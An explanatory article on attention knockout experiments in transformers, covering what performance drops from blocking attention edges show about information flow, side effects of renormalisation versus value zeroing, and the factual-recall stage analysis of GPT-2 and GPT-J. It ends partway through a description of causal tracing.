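# What a performance drop after blocking attention edges shows about information flow in a transformer

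## What is inferred when blocking an attention edge hurts a model's answer?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each piece of the text. Attention lets each vector take in information from the vectors before it. In an attention knockout experiment, a researcher blocks one piece of the text from attending to another, runs the model again, and records how much worse the answer becomes. If it becomes much worse, researchers commonly infer that important information passes between the two pieces. The method took its present form in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to questions of fact. By 2026 researchers were using it on models that transcribe speech, answer questions about images and control robots.

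### How information moves between positions

One prompt in that 2023 paper is "Beats Music is owned by", and the next word should be "Apple". A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each word here is one token, there are five positions, from "Beats" at position 1 to "by" at position 5. Each position starts with a vector that encodes its token. The model passes all five vectors through a stack of layers (48 in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied, 28 in GPT-J). It then uses only the resulting vector at the last position to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

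Each layer adds to a position's vector. Leaving out normalisation and bias terms,

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what a small feed-forward network (the MLP) adds. The running sum at one position is its residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, because later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote there.

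Every layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. From the residual stream at each position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, and the results decide how much of each value it passes on:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

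$d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, $s_{ij}$ is the attention score and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The middle formula is the softmax, which makes each query's weights positive and makes them sum to one. This design comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, and $e^{-\infty}$ is zero. So "by" can read all five positions, while "Beats" can read only itself.

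An attention edge is the link through which one head in one layer carries information from a key position to a query position. Suppose a head at "by" gives "Music" a weight of 0.6 and each of the other four positions 0.1. The head multiplies the value vector at "Music" by 0.6 and, after one more matrix multiplication, adds the result to the residual stream at "by". To block this edge, a researcher sets its score to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later positions. The other weights then rise so that they again sum to one.

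Attention is the only part of a standard transformer that moves information from one position to another. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, and additions to the residual stream stay within their position. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers. Given the example prompt, it could use only the last token, "by", so the best it could do is predict whatever usually follows "by". *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) relies on the same fact. If a researcher blocks all attention to the trigger tokens, the feed-forward networks cannot carry the trigger to the last position. So when a model completes the prompt with "Apple" because of the words "Beats Music", we know from the architecture alone that information about those words crossed at least one attention edge.

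However, very little follows from this about any particular edge. Five positions allow fifteen edges per head per layer, counting each position's edge to itself. The content of "Music" could go straight to "by" in layer 20, or to "owned" in layer 3 and from there to "by" in layer 10. The experiments are meant to find out which of these happens.

### Why researchers block edges instead of reading weights

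*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged the practice of reading attention weights as a ranking of what mattered to the model. Jain and Wallace worked mainly with recurrent networks that had one attention layer on top, not with transformers. They found that the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of deleting the word. They could also often find a very different set of weights that left the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste", and the output was still 0.01 under an alternative set that favoured "was".

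Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a test closer to a knockout. They set the largest attention weight to zero, scaled up the others to sum to one, and checked whether a text classifier changed its decision. Their main recurrent model kept the same decision in more than 84 per cent of cases on each of four datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention weights can be an explanation without being the only possible one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the substituted weights from the parameters that compute them, and so had not shown that any trained model would attend in that way. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should use attention to rank input words when saliency methods exist for that purpose. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in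 *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe this dispute as the origin of the later shift from observing attention to intervening on it.

Blocking an attention edge answers part of the complaint about attention weights, because it can test whether later layers use the information the edge carries. A weight of 0.6 on "Music" determines how much of its value vector reaches "by", but later layers may not use that vector. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to blocking, since a blocked head runs with weights that its own parameters would not have produced.

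The term "knockout" comes from genetics. A geneticist inactivates one gene in a mouse, compares the animal with normal mice, and infers the gene's probable function from the differences. Geva and colleagues cite both genetic analysis and *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) as inspirations. That paper had used "knockout" for a coarser intervention, replacing the output of whole attention heads with an average.

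Removing a gene can also mislead geneticists about what it does. *Genetic compensation* reports that mice lacking the gene *Rpl22* show no defect in making proteins, because a related gene that the RPL22 protein normally represses becomes more active. According to *Function Over Form*, laboratories can mutate more than 80 per cent of the genes of baker's yeast, one at a time, with little effect on viability, but this does not mean that those genes do nothing. The analogy with models is limited because a mouse that grows up without a gene has time to adapt, whereas a model's parameters stay fixed and any compensation has to happen within a single run. Wang and colleagues show that such compensation does happen.

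### The inference, step by step

In the example, a researcher blocks "by" from reading "Beats" and "Music" in a window of neighbouring layers, and the probability of "Apple" falls. Geva and colleagues found that similar blocking reduced the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. The full argument from this fall to a claim about the model is as follows.

1. The block removes what the edge carried.
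2. The block changes nothing else that matters for the answer.
3. The answer gets worse.
4. Therefore the model needed what the edge carried.
5. Therefore the edge belongs to the circuit that the model normally uses.

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's network of computations responsible for some behaviour. Papers seldom spell out all five lines of the argument. *Direct or Mediated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states its core by treating a larger degradation as stronger evidence that the blocked pathway is functionally important. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of robot-control models, uses knockout to test whether pathways between tokens are "causally required".

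Premise 1 is true of the edge, but the information may still get through by another route. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes an experiment on models that answer yes-or-no questions about images, in which the answer position is blocked from attending to the question at every text layer. The tokens between the question and the answer can still attend to the question, and the answer position can still attend to those tokens, so the question's content arrives in two hops. Similarly, "owned" may hold a good deal of information about "Beats Music" by the middle layers. Geva and colleagues call this leakage, and they block several layers at once partly to reduce it. Leakage tends to make drops smaller, so it weakens the inference from a small drop that nothing passed more than the inference from a large drop that something did.

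When the drop is large, premise 2 is the weak point. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a value inside a model can hurt its performance. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts something misleading, so that the model treats the prompt as a different prompt or enters a state that no training text produced. A drop includes both effects, but only the part caused by deletion is evidence about what the original value carried.

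To separate them, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 11.1 per cent of the loss with zero and 33 per cent of the loss with the component's mean value. Neither zero nor the best constant holds any information about the sentence, so the difference between their losses is all spoofing. These figures are for whole heads and feed-forward blocks. Blocking an edge is a milder change than zeroing a head, so the share of spoofing may well be lower. Still, spoofing can make a component look nine times as important as it is, which is too large an error to ignore. Because a knockout changes the computation and not the input, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) applies the usual remedy of also blocking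 other kinds of edges in the same layers as controls.

The size of the drop in premise 3 depends on how it is measured. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports the change in the mean log probability of the correct answer as a percentage of its value before the block. A fall of 0.5 is then a 100 per cent loss for a model that started at −0.5 but a 25 per cent loss for one that started at −2, so the more confident model looks four times as dependent on the edge. Zhang and colleagues test mainly examples that the model gets right without any block, because a change in an already wrong answer is hard to interpret.

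If all three premises hold, step 4 follows, but step 5 does not. The best-known reason comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the last position. When they knocked out these "name movers", other heads, which they call backup name movers, took over the copying. Knocking out the backups as well should then hurt the answer, even though the model does not use them to copy the name in an ordinary run. A wide block may create the same situation unnoticed, if blocking the early layers pushes the model onto a fallback route and blocking the later layers cuts that route too.

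### What "functionally important" can mean

Much of the disagreement about knockouts comes from the word "important", which can stand for any of three claims about an edge.

The most modest inference is that the model needs these edges under this particular block, meaning that its answer is worse when they are removed in these layers. This is close to what the experiment measures. Zhang and colleagues mostly limit themselves to this inference. In four audio models, they blocked three pathways in turn, five layers at a time. Speech recognition generally suffered most when they blocked direct attention from the answer to the audio. Question answering generally suffered more when they blocked attention from the prompt to the audio or from the answer to the prompt. They take this as evidence of the pathways' relative importance in the two tasks, and say that it does not identify a unique circuit.

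A stronger claim is that the edge carries information specific to the prompt, which would change if "Beats Music is owned by" began with "YouTube" instead. An edge can be necessary for the answer without carrying such information. Wang and colleagues point out that a head's output may contain a constant part, such as a signal that a name comes next, as well as a part that varies, such as which name it is, and that later components may rely on the constant part. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to the first position usually hurts the prediction substantially, whatever token is there. In the Beats Music prompt, the first position is also half of the subject, so blocking attention to the subject removes both information about the subject and whatever the first position contributes regardless of its token.

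Blocking a second edge for comparison can help show whether a performance drop is specific to the first. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) tests heads that seem to link a cultural item in a story to the identity associated with it. It blocks the edge through which that identity attends to the item and, as a control, the edge through which an unrelated identity attends to the same item. If the link is specific, only the first block should weaken it.

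Most people want a knockout to show that the model uses the edge in its normal run (step 5). The backup name movers show how an edge can be needed without being used in that run, and the reverse is also possible. An edge may bring the subject to "by" every time the model runs, while another route can carry it if the edge is blocked, much as a second gene compensates for the loss of *Rpl22*. Blocking such an edge would hardly reduce performance.

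## How is an edge blocked, and what else does the block change?

Inferring information flow from a performance drop assumes that blocking an edge removes what the edge carried and changes nothing else that matters. But every block also raises the remaining attention weights, so the head passes on more of the other positions' content than it normally would. For a single head, this side effect can be calculated exactly.

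### The operation

To block attention edges, a researcher chooses which positions to restrict (the queries), which positions they can no longer attend to (the keys), and the heads and layers where the block applies. For "Beats Music is owned by", Geva and colleagues would block attention from "by" (the query) to "Beats" and "Music" (the keys) in all heads, across a window of nine layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J.

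1. The model processes the prompt as usual up to the first layer of the window.
2. Each chosen head computes its attention scores, and the researcher adds minus infinity to the scores of the chosen edges.
3. The softmax gives the blocked edges a weight of zero and scales up the query's other weights by a common factor.
4. The head sums the value vectors with these new weights, and the rest of the layer runs as usual.
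5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat in the other layers of the window. The later layers run without interference and produce the probabilities.

Geva and colleagues move the window through the model's layers and record the relative change in the answer's probability at each step. They do the same for the positions outside the subject and for the edge from the last position to itself. At least one key has to stay unblocked, since otherwise the softmax would divide zero by zero.

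Blocking an edge leaves the model's parameters unchanged. When the query is the last position, "by", only the residual stream at that position changes, because no other position can attend to it. The keys and values at "Beats" and "Music" are therefore the same as in a normal run in every layer. If a researcher instead blocks "owned" from attending to "Music", the vector at "owned" changes, which affects what "by" receives from "owned" in later layers.

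### What changes in one head

Suppose the blocked keys together held a weight of $m$. Write $\bar v_B$ for the average value of the blocked keys and $\bar v_R$ for the average value of the remaining keys, each weighted by attention. The head's normal output is

$$o = m\,\bar v_B + (1-m)\,\bar v_R$$

After the block, each remaining weight is its old value divided by $1-m$. The remaining keys keep their proportions and now make up the whole output, which is therefore $\bar v_R$. The change is

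$$\bar v_R - o = m\,(\bar v_R - \bar v_B)$$

Value zeroing, which keeps all the weights and sets the blocked value vectors to zero, changes the output by $-m\,\bar v_B$ instead.

If three keys have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scalar values 4, 1 and 0, the normal output is 2.3. Blocking the first key raises the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4 and gives an output of 0.6. Zeroing the first key's value leaves the weights unchanged and gives 0.3. The two results differ by 0.3 because renormalisation after blocking increases the contribution of the remaining keys.

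So blocking an edge removes information from one position and also increases the weight on the others. If the other positions hold the same content, their average is close to the original one and the output hardly changes. The output can also change when the blocked edge contributed nothing to the sum. If the first key's value is 0 and the other two are both 4, blocking the first key raises the output from 2 to 4, and the whole change comes from the added weight on the other keys.

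A block also preserves any component that all the value vectors share. If we add 10 to each value in the original example, the block lowers the output from 12.3 to 10.6, the same drop of 1.7 as before. With value zeroing, the drop grows from 2 to 7. If later layers rely on a constant signal that this head sends regardless of which positions it attends to, value zeroing weakens that signal but a block does not.

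The larger the share $m$ of the weight that the blocked keys held, the more the remaining weights grow. If the blocked keys held 10 per cent, the remaining weights grow by a factor of 1.11. If they held 99 per cent, the remaining weights grow by a factor of 100, and keys that together held only 1 per cent of the weight now determine the head's entire output.

### Keeping the weights and changing the value

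*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing to measure how much one token's vector depends on another token. The paper applies the edit to all heads of one layer at a time, runs the rest of that layer, and takes the cosine distance between the token's new output vector and the original one. This distance doesn't measure whether the model's answer changes.

The main tests used BERT and sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with the verb hidden. Only "pictures" shows that the verb should be "do" and not "does". Value zeroing picked out such cue words better than the other methods that score each layer separately, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. The paper does not delete the token itself because that would change the input vector, and therefore the queries, keys and attention pattern. Blocking an edge also changes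 the attention weights, but less drastically than deletion, because the remaining weights keep the same proportions.

Value zeroing also has a side effect, because it removes part of the sum that forms the head's output and puts nothing in its place. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) measured how many keys nine language models need to stay close to their normal loss when only the keys with the largest weights are kept for every query, head and layer. The study dropped the other keys either without rescaling, which has the same effect as zeroing their values, or with renormalisation. Renormalising could substantially reduce the number of keys needed, so some of the damage from dropping keys without rescaling comes from the missing weight rather than the missing content. This does not show that renormalisation is harmless in a knockout,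 because the study dropped the keys with the smallest weights, whereas a knockout usually targets keys that the researcher expects to matter.

One can also keep the attention weights and replace the value with one from another input, such as the value at the same position in a prompt about YouTube. All three edits change the head's output by $m$ times the difference between a substitute and $\bar v_B$. The substitute is the average value of the remaining keys for a block, zero for value zeroing, and the other input's value for a replacement. If that other value were 3 in the example, the output would be 1.8. Only replacement directly tests whether it matters which input the value came from.

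### Three edits, three answers

In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) made all three edits to the same tokens in π0.5, a model that controls a simulated household robot. The model reads a start token, images and an instruction, and over ten steps turns noise into a plan of 50 action tokens. The robot carries out the first five actions, then the model plans again. The researchers compared every edited run with an unedited run that had the same observation and initial noise. They call attention knockout "score masking".

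The start token receives a great deal of attention and has a small value vector. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In layer 1 it gets 78 per cent of the attention weight on average, and its value vector has a length of 0.73, against a median of 12.5 for image tokens. Zheng and colleagues measured the root-mean-square change in the final plan after each edit, using 15 initial states. The median change was 0.238 for zeroing the value, 0.036 for masking and 0.003 for replacing the value with one from another observation. For comparison, two unedited plans made from different noise differed by about 0.33 in another sample.

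Replacement alone would suggest that the start token hardly matters, while zeroing alone would suggest that it matters a lot. These results are compatible because the start token's value is nearly the same in every observation. Replacement therefore exchanges it for something almost identical, while zeroing removes a constant contribution that later computation depends on.

The result for masking is harder to explain. Masking had less effect than zeroing, yet it caused a larger immediate change in the attention output, 5.67 on average against 2.96. Zheng and colleagues calculated these changes while holding the queries, keys and values of the normal run fixed. The result is evidence against the explanation that masking did less because the remaining keys made up for most of the lost contribution. They had to leave out queries that gave the start token almost all their attention, which removed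 about half the queries in layer 1.

The formulas above probably explain this order. Zeroing subtracts $m$ times a small vector, while masking adds $m$ times the average of the other tokens' value vectors, which are much longer. Yet masking, which made the larger immediate change, had less than a sixth of zeroing's effect on the final plan. So the size of a change inside one head is a poor predictor of its effect on the output, which also depends on the direction of the change and how later layers process it.

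Zheng and colleagues then ran the robot for 50 episodes on each of five tasks. They edited the start token in one set of runs and the first and last action tokens in another.

| Edit | Start token: median change in plan | Start token: successes out of 250 | First and last action tokens: successes out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 | 113 |
| Masking | 0.036 | 116 | 121 |
| Value zeroing | 0.238 | 140 | 120 |
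| Replacement | 0.003 | 107 | 104 |

Zeroing the start token's value moved the robot's plan further than any other edit did, and it also raised the task success rate by 13.2 percentage points. A second run of the same edit raised it by 6 points, and halving the value raised it by 5.6. Zheng and colleagues do not know why this happens. Masking the start token raised the success rate by 3.6 points, which is compatible with no effect.

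The differences for the first and last action tokens are also small. Two runs of the same unedited policy disagreed on the outcome of 7 to 11 per cent of episodes, because the order of the GPU's arithmetic varies. Masking and zeroing gave slight gains that could be chance. Substituting values from three different scenes lowered success by 3.6, 7.2 and 3.2 points. If these small drops are real, misleading content was more harmful than missing content, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing.

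As a control, Zheng and colleagues replaced the values of the third and fourth action tokens, and successes fell from 113 to 42. Replacing the third and fifth reduced them to 50. The policy therefore responds to the content of these middle tokens. The damage does not simply follow the size of the edit, since with two of the three scenes, replacing the first and last tokens changed the executed actions more than replacing the middle ones did. But Zheng and colleagues neither masked nor zeroed the middle tokens, so the experiment does not show whether a knockout would have revealed the policy's dependence on them. Comparing them with the first and last tokens is also uneven, because the robot carries out all of these middle actions but never the last action of a plan.

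In another experiment in the study, Zheng and colleagues changed the attention weights without blocking any edge. Each action token kept its total weight on the 50 action tokens but spread it evenly over them. On three of the tasks, the robot's successes fell from 58 to 6 out of 150. When they instead gave each head a fixed profile of weights that depended only on the distance between tokens, the robot succeeded 64 times. Changing how a head distributes its attention can therefore greatly reduce performance even when no position is blocked. Renormalisation after a block is a gentler change because it preserves the proportions among the remaining keys, but it could in principle do the same kind of damage.

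### Estimating a knockout from gradients

Knocking out every head separately takes many runs, since a mid-sized model has more than a thousand heads. In *WISH*, Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) estimate the results from gradients instead. They study models that describe images, to find the heads through which a word such as "sheep" depends on the picture. They measure the word's logit at each head's layer, which is the score the word would get before the final softmax if the model stopped there.

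Let $g_j$ be the rate at which this logit rises as the head puts more weight on key $j$, and let $\bar g = \sum_k \alpha_k g_k$ be the average rate over all keys, weighted by attention. If a researcher blocks a set $B$ of keys with total weight $m$, the estimated fall in the logit is

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in B} \alpha_j\,(g_j - \bar g)}{1 - m}$$

Subtracting $\bar g$ accounts for the weight that moves to other keys, so blocking a key causes a drop only if that key supports the word more than the average key does. But $\bar g$ still includes the blocked keys, which cannot take over any weight, and the denominator corrects for this. The whole expression simplifies to $m(\bar g_B - \bar g_R)$, where $\bar g_B$ and $\bar g_R$ are the average gradients of the blocked and remaining keys. This is the formula for one head, with gradients in place of values and the sign reversed because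 $\Delta$ measures a drop.

If the logit in the earlier example were the head's output, the gradients would be 4, 1 and 0, with a weighted average of 2.3. The numerator would be $0.5 \times (4 - 2.3) = 0.85$, and dividing it by 0.5 gives 1.7, which matches the fall from 2.3 to 0.6. The more familiar product of weight and gradient, $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, would give the fall under value zeroing.

In a real model the estimate is approximate, because the feed-forward network and the normalisation are not linear and a block is not a small change. To rank heads, Wahba and colleagues applied the formula only to the image tokens that support the word, so that tokens counting against the word would not cancel out that support. They checked the ranking against exact knockouts of the same tokens. For the typical word, the rank correlation across heads was at least 0.999 in each of six models.

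The approximation is faster and uses less memory because it needs one backward pass per layer for all its heads together. Exact knockouts took 1.4 to 1.5 times as long for a single word, and 10.7 to 12.7 times as long in batches of 1,024 words. They also needed about 3 to 4 gigabytes of memory per batch, compared with roughly 0.6 for the approximation.

This accuracy applies to the logit at the head's own layer, not to the drop in the model's answer. When Wahba and colleagues ranked heads by the exact change in the final log probability, they got different heads, whose heatmaps overlapped less with the named object, by 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points. They conclude that the final probability does not necessarily show where a head reads its evidence. The formula can find candidate heads for explaining a drop in the answer with little compute, but those heads still need an actual knockout.

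### How many heads and how many layers

Geva and colleagues block all the heads of a layer at once, so their results cannot show whether a few heads account for most of the effect. Wahba and colleagues found that a few do in the models they studied. They took the top heads for each word, usually around 60 or 70, and blocked them together from attending to the image. The word's log probability fell by 0.21 to 0.88 on one dataset and by 0.53 to 1.75 on another. A fall of 1.75 leaves a word with about a sixth of its original probability. Blocking random sets of the same size changed the log probability by at most 0.04. Blocking the heads that attended most to the image produced on average no more than 37 per cent of the effect of blocking the top heads, so a large attention weight on the image was again a weak sign that a head mattered for the word.

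When several layers are blocked, the calculation for one head is exact only in the first, where the query position still has its normal vector. By the next layer that vector has changed, so its query differs and its attention would be spread differently even if that layer were not blocked. By the end of a nine-layer window, the share $m$ that the block removes may be far from the share these edges hold in a normal run. The effect of a window is therefore not the sum of nine single-layer effects.

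The same window also covers a much larger share of a shallow model. Nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J are both a little under a fifth of the model. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) used nine-layer windows on models of several sizes, and in the smallest models this was 37.5 per cent of all layers. Those models lost much more of the answer's probability than the larger ones, but a bigger drop in a small model may only mean that more of it was blocked. Endy and colleagues recommend narrower windows for small models.

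### Blocking an edge in a model without attention

Mamba models have no softmax attention. Each layer instead keeps a running state, which it partly fades and updates at every token. The effect of an earlier token on a later one through this state can still be written as an entry in a matrix that resembles a table of attention weights, but removing that entry may not fully block the edge. When Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, the model could often still refer to the removed token. A short convolution mixes each token into the next three before the state update, so those three carry some of its content past the cut. A non-linear function after the convolution makes this leaked content hard to calculate and subtract. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore replaced the token's input to the convolution with an average vector,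 which stops the layer from passing the token's content to any later token. This also disturbs every position between that token and the last one, so they could not make strong claims about what information reaches the last position directly.

Endy and colleagues went back to setting single entries to zero, for 672 facts. Blocking the last token from the subject in the later middle layers lowered the answer's probability, much as in GPT-2. This suggests that the edit removes something the models need, though the convolution may still let part of the subject through. The edit is also less like the one in GPT-2 than the shared name "knockout" implies. Mamba's entries do not have to sum to one, so the others do not rise when one is set to zero, and the edit is closer to value zeroing. It also remains unexplained why blocking the last token from itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised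 the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been.

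## How did the factual-recall experiments argue from drops to stages of information flow?

A drop suggests that the last position depended on information from the blocked positions. Geva and colleagues compared drops across layers to try to infer when it depended on that information. In 2023 they concluded that GPT-2 and GPT-J recall a fact in three stages. Early layers add related facts to the subject's vector, the last position takes in information about which attribute of the subject is requested, and it then extracts the answer from the subject's vector. Later studies have repeated parts of this account and amended others.

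### Two curves and an order

The prompts came from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) published with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Geva and colleagues kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. They divided the positions before the last one into the subject and the rest, which they called the relation. In the Beats Music prompt, the relation is "is owned".

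Moving the window through the layers gave one curve of drops for each set. Blocking the subject lowered the probability most in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the relation had its largest effect in earlier layers, where it lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent.

The argument from these curves to "relation first, then subject" is roughly as follows. Blocking the last position's attention to the relation lowers performance in early layers, so the last position needs to read the relation there. Blocking it in later layers lowers performance less, presumably because the last position already has the information it needs. Blocking attention to the subject lowers performance most in later layers, so the last position picks up the subject there.

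This argument is stronger for the relation than for the subject. If the last position, "by", receives information from "Beats Music" in layer 5 and again in layer 30, blocking layer 5 may not lower performance, because layer 30 supplies the same information. A late peak for the subject therefore shows that the last position still depends on information from the subject in late layers, but it doesn't rule out that the position received some earlier. The early peak for the relation is better evidence of timing, because the later layers could have made up for the block but did not.

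Blocking the first position does damage whatever token is there, which makes both curves harder to interpret. The damage adds to the subject's drop when the subject comes first, as in the Beats Music prompt, and to the relation's drop when the relation comes first, as in "The mother tongue of Pietro Mennea is". Geva and colleagues separated the two kinds of prompt and found that the subject's drop occurred in the same layers in both. When the relation came first, blocking it did more harm, and the harm extended across all the layers.

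They then repeated the experiment but left the first position readable. The peaks remained, but the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60 to 40 per cent. In GPT-J, blocking the relation anywhere in layers 5 to 20 had caused a steady drop of about 20 per cent, which now fell to less than 5 per cent.

Endy and colleagues concede that a knockout puts the model in an unnatural state, which could by itself explain any change in probability, but they argue that a drop confined to certain layers points to specific missing information. The first-position check gives them some support, because removing one source of general damage flattened the curve between the peaks but left the peaks in place. But general damage could also peak at certain layers, since the attention weight on the subject differs from layer to layer, and so does the amount of renormalisation that blocking it causes.

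The appendix of Geva and colleagues' paper has a better-controlled comparison. They blocked all the subject tokens except one and varied which one stayed readable. GPT-2's prediction was usually preserved when that token was the last one of the name. When it was any other token, the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent. Both blocks remove nearly the same number of edges from the same part of the prompt, so the number of blocked edges can't explain the difference. This result is good evidence that information about the subject has gathered at the subject's last token by the time the last position reads it.

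### What the last position reads

None of these drops shows what information passes along the edges. To find that out, Geva and colleagues multiplied the model's internal vectors by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into scores for the next token. For the vector at the last token of "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2, "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark" get high scores.

To measure this across subjects, the researchers took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the subject's last token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, well above the share at other positions. The average of the subject's input embeddings gave a share of only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2, so the model adds most of these associations as it runs. When the researchers set the output of ten consecutive early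 feed-forward networks to zero, the share at layer 40 fell by about 88 per cent, whereas removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 per cent. These results are the basis for the enrichment stage, but the measure is loose because each subject's list of acceptable words had more than a thousand entries and only one of them is needed to answer the prompt.

The evidence for the extraction stage comes from applying the same matrix to what attention adds at the last position. Geva and colleagues call it an extraction event when the top-scoring token is the model's final answer. In GPT-2, 68.2 per cent of the queries had an extraction event in at least one layer, and these events occurred in the layers where blocking attention to the subject reduced performance most. When the matrix was applied to the subject's own vector at that point, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average. Attention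 had therefore selected one association among many rather than just copying the most prominent one.

They also tested whether extraction depends on enrichment by giving later attention layers the subject's vectors from an earlier layer. This leaves every attention edge open and changes only the information it carries. The extraction rate fell by up to 50 per cent, and it fell less when the early vectors came from other positions. An early vector is an unusual input to a late layer, which might itself lower the rate, but the larger drop for the subject than for the relation is hard to explain if the subject's enriched content does not matter.

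### The extraction rate needs a baseline

Geva and colleagues then combined the two methods by measuring extraction events while blocking attention from the last position. The rates below are percentages of queries.

| What the last position could not read | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| Itself | 39.4 | 46.7 |
| Last subject token | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| All subject tokens | 30.2 | 27.8 |
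| All non-subject tokens | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| Everything except itself | 32.9 | 24.8 |
| Everything except itself and the last subject token | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| Everything except the first position | 0 | 0 |

On its own, the fall from 68.2 to 30.2 per cent in GPT-2 suggests that more than half of the extraction events depend on reading the subject, but blocking only the last position's attention to itself already lowers the rate to 39.4 per cent. That edge brings in nothing from elsewhere in the prompt, and the last position keeps its own content in the residual stream anyway. When Endy and colleagues blocked the same edge in Llama 3 and Mistral, two newer families of transformers, the answer's probability changed little.

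The effect on extraction is probably large because the measure is strict. An extraction counts only if one particular token out of about 50,000 ranks first, and any change in the mixture of values can push that token out of first place. Compared with blocking the self-edge, blocking the subject lowers extraction by another 9 percentage points in GPT-2 and another 19 in GPT-J. These further drops give some support to the claim that attention extracts the answer from the subject, but much less than the raw figures seem to give, and the support is stronger in GPT-J than in GPT-2.

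In the row where the last position can attend only to itself, attention cannot fetch anything from the subject in the blocked layers. Yet in GPT-2 the attention output still matches the answer in about a third of the queries. Some extraction events therefore cannot be transfers from the subject in the layer where they occur. Attention may instead be repeating an answer that the last position already holds.

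The rates are not simply additive either. GPT-2 has more extraction events when the last position can read only itself and the last subject token than when it can read everything except itself. Geva and colleagues take the 44.4 per cent figure as a sign that the critical information is concentrated at those two positions. Renormalisation may also contribute to that figure, because blocking the other positions moves all the attention weight onto these two.

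### What a window can locate

Blocking attention edges in a single layer often has no effect, so the curves are made by blocking a window of adjacent layers, which makes it harder to tell in which layer a transfer happens. A nine-layer window centred on layer 30 of GPT-2 covers layers 26 to 34. Suppose information about the subject can reach the last position only in layer 30. Every window centred on a layer from 26 to 34 then blocks the transfer, so the drop appears nine layers wide.

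Suppose instead that it can obtain the subject in any layer from 28 to 32, and that one reading is enough. Only a window that covers all five layers causes a drop, and its centre must lie between layers 28 and 32. The drop is now only five layers wide, even though more layers can make the transfer. So a narrow peak does not mean that few layers take part.

Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers, the widest covering three quarters of GPT-J. The drops grew with the window, but the drop from blocking attention to the relation still peaked in earlier layers than the drop from blocking attention to the subject. They expected larger drops because blocking more edges prevents the model from processing the prompt properly. The size of a drop from a wide window is therefore less trustworthy, since it includes general damage as well as the loss of particular information.

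Blocking the last position's attention to the relation in one layer at a time made no significant difference in GPT-2. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers. If so, the relation does not move in any single layer. The early peak in the performance drop comes from blocking a group of layers together.

Endy and colleagues found the same trade-off in Mamba models with windows of 1 to 15 layers. Narrow windows produced short, sharp drops at particular layers, and wide ones produced larger and smoother drops. The subject mattered most in the later middle layers at every width. Running several widths is an easy way to check whether a stage is an effect of the window, but it cannot show which of two peaks comes first if they are closer together than the narrowest window that still produces a drop.

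### Where information sits and where it moves

Before attention knockout, the main method for locating facts in a model was causal tracing, a three-run procedure that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022.

1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves all its internal vectors.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the subject's input embeddings, which usually ruins the answer.
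3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but puts back one saved vector, at one position and layer, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

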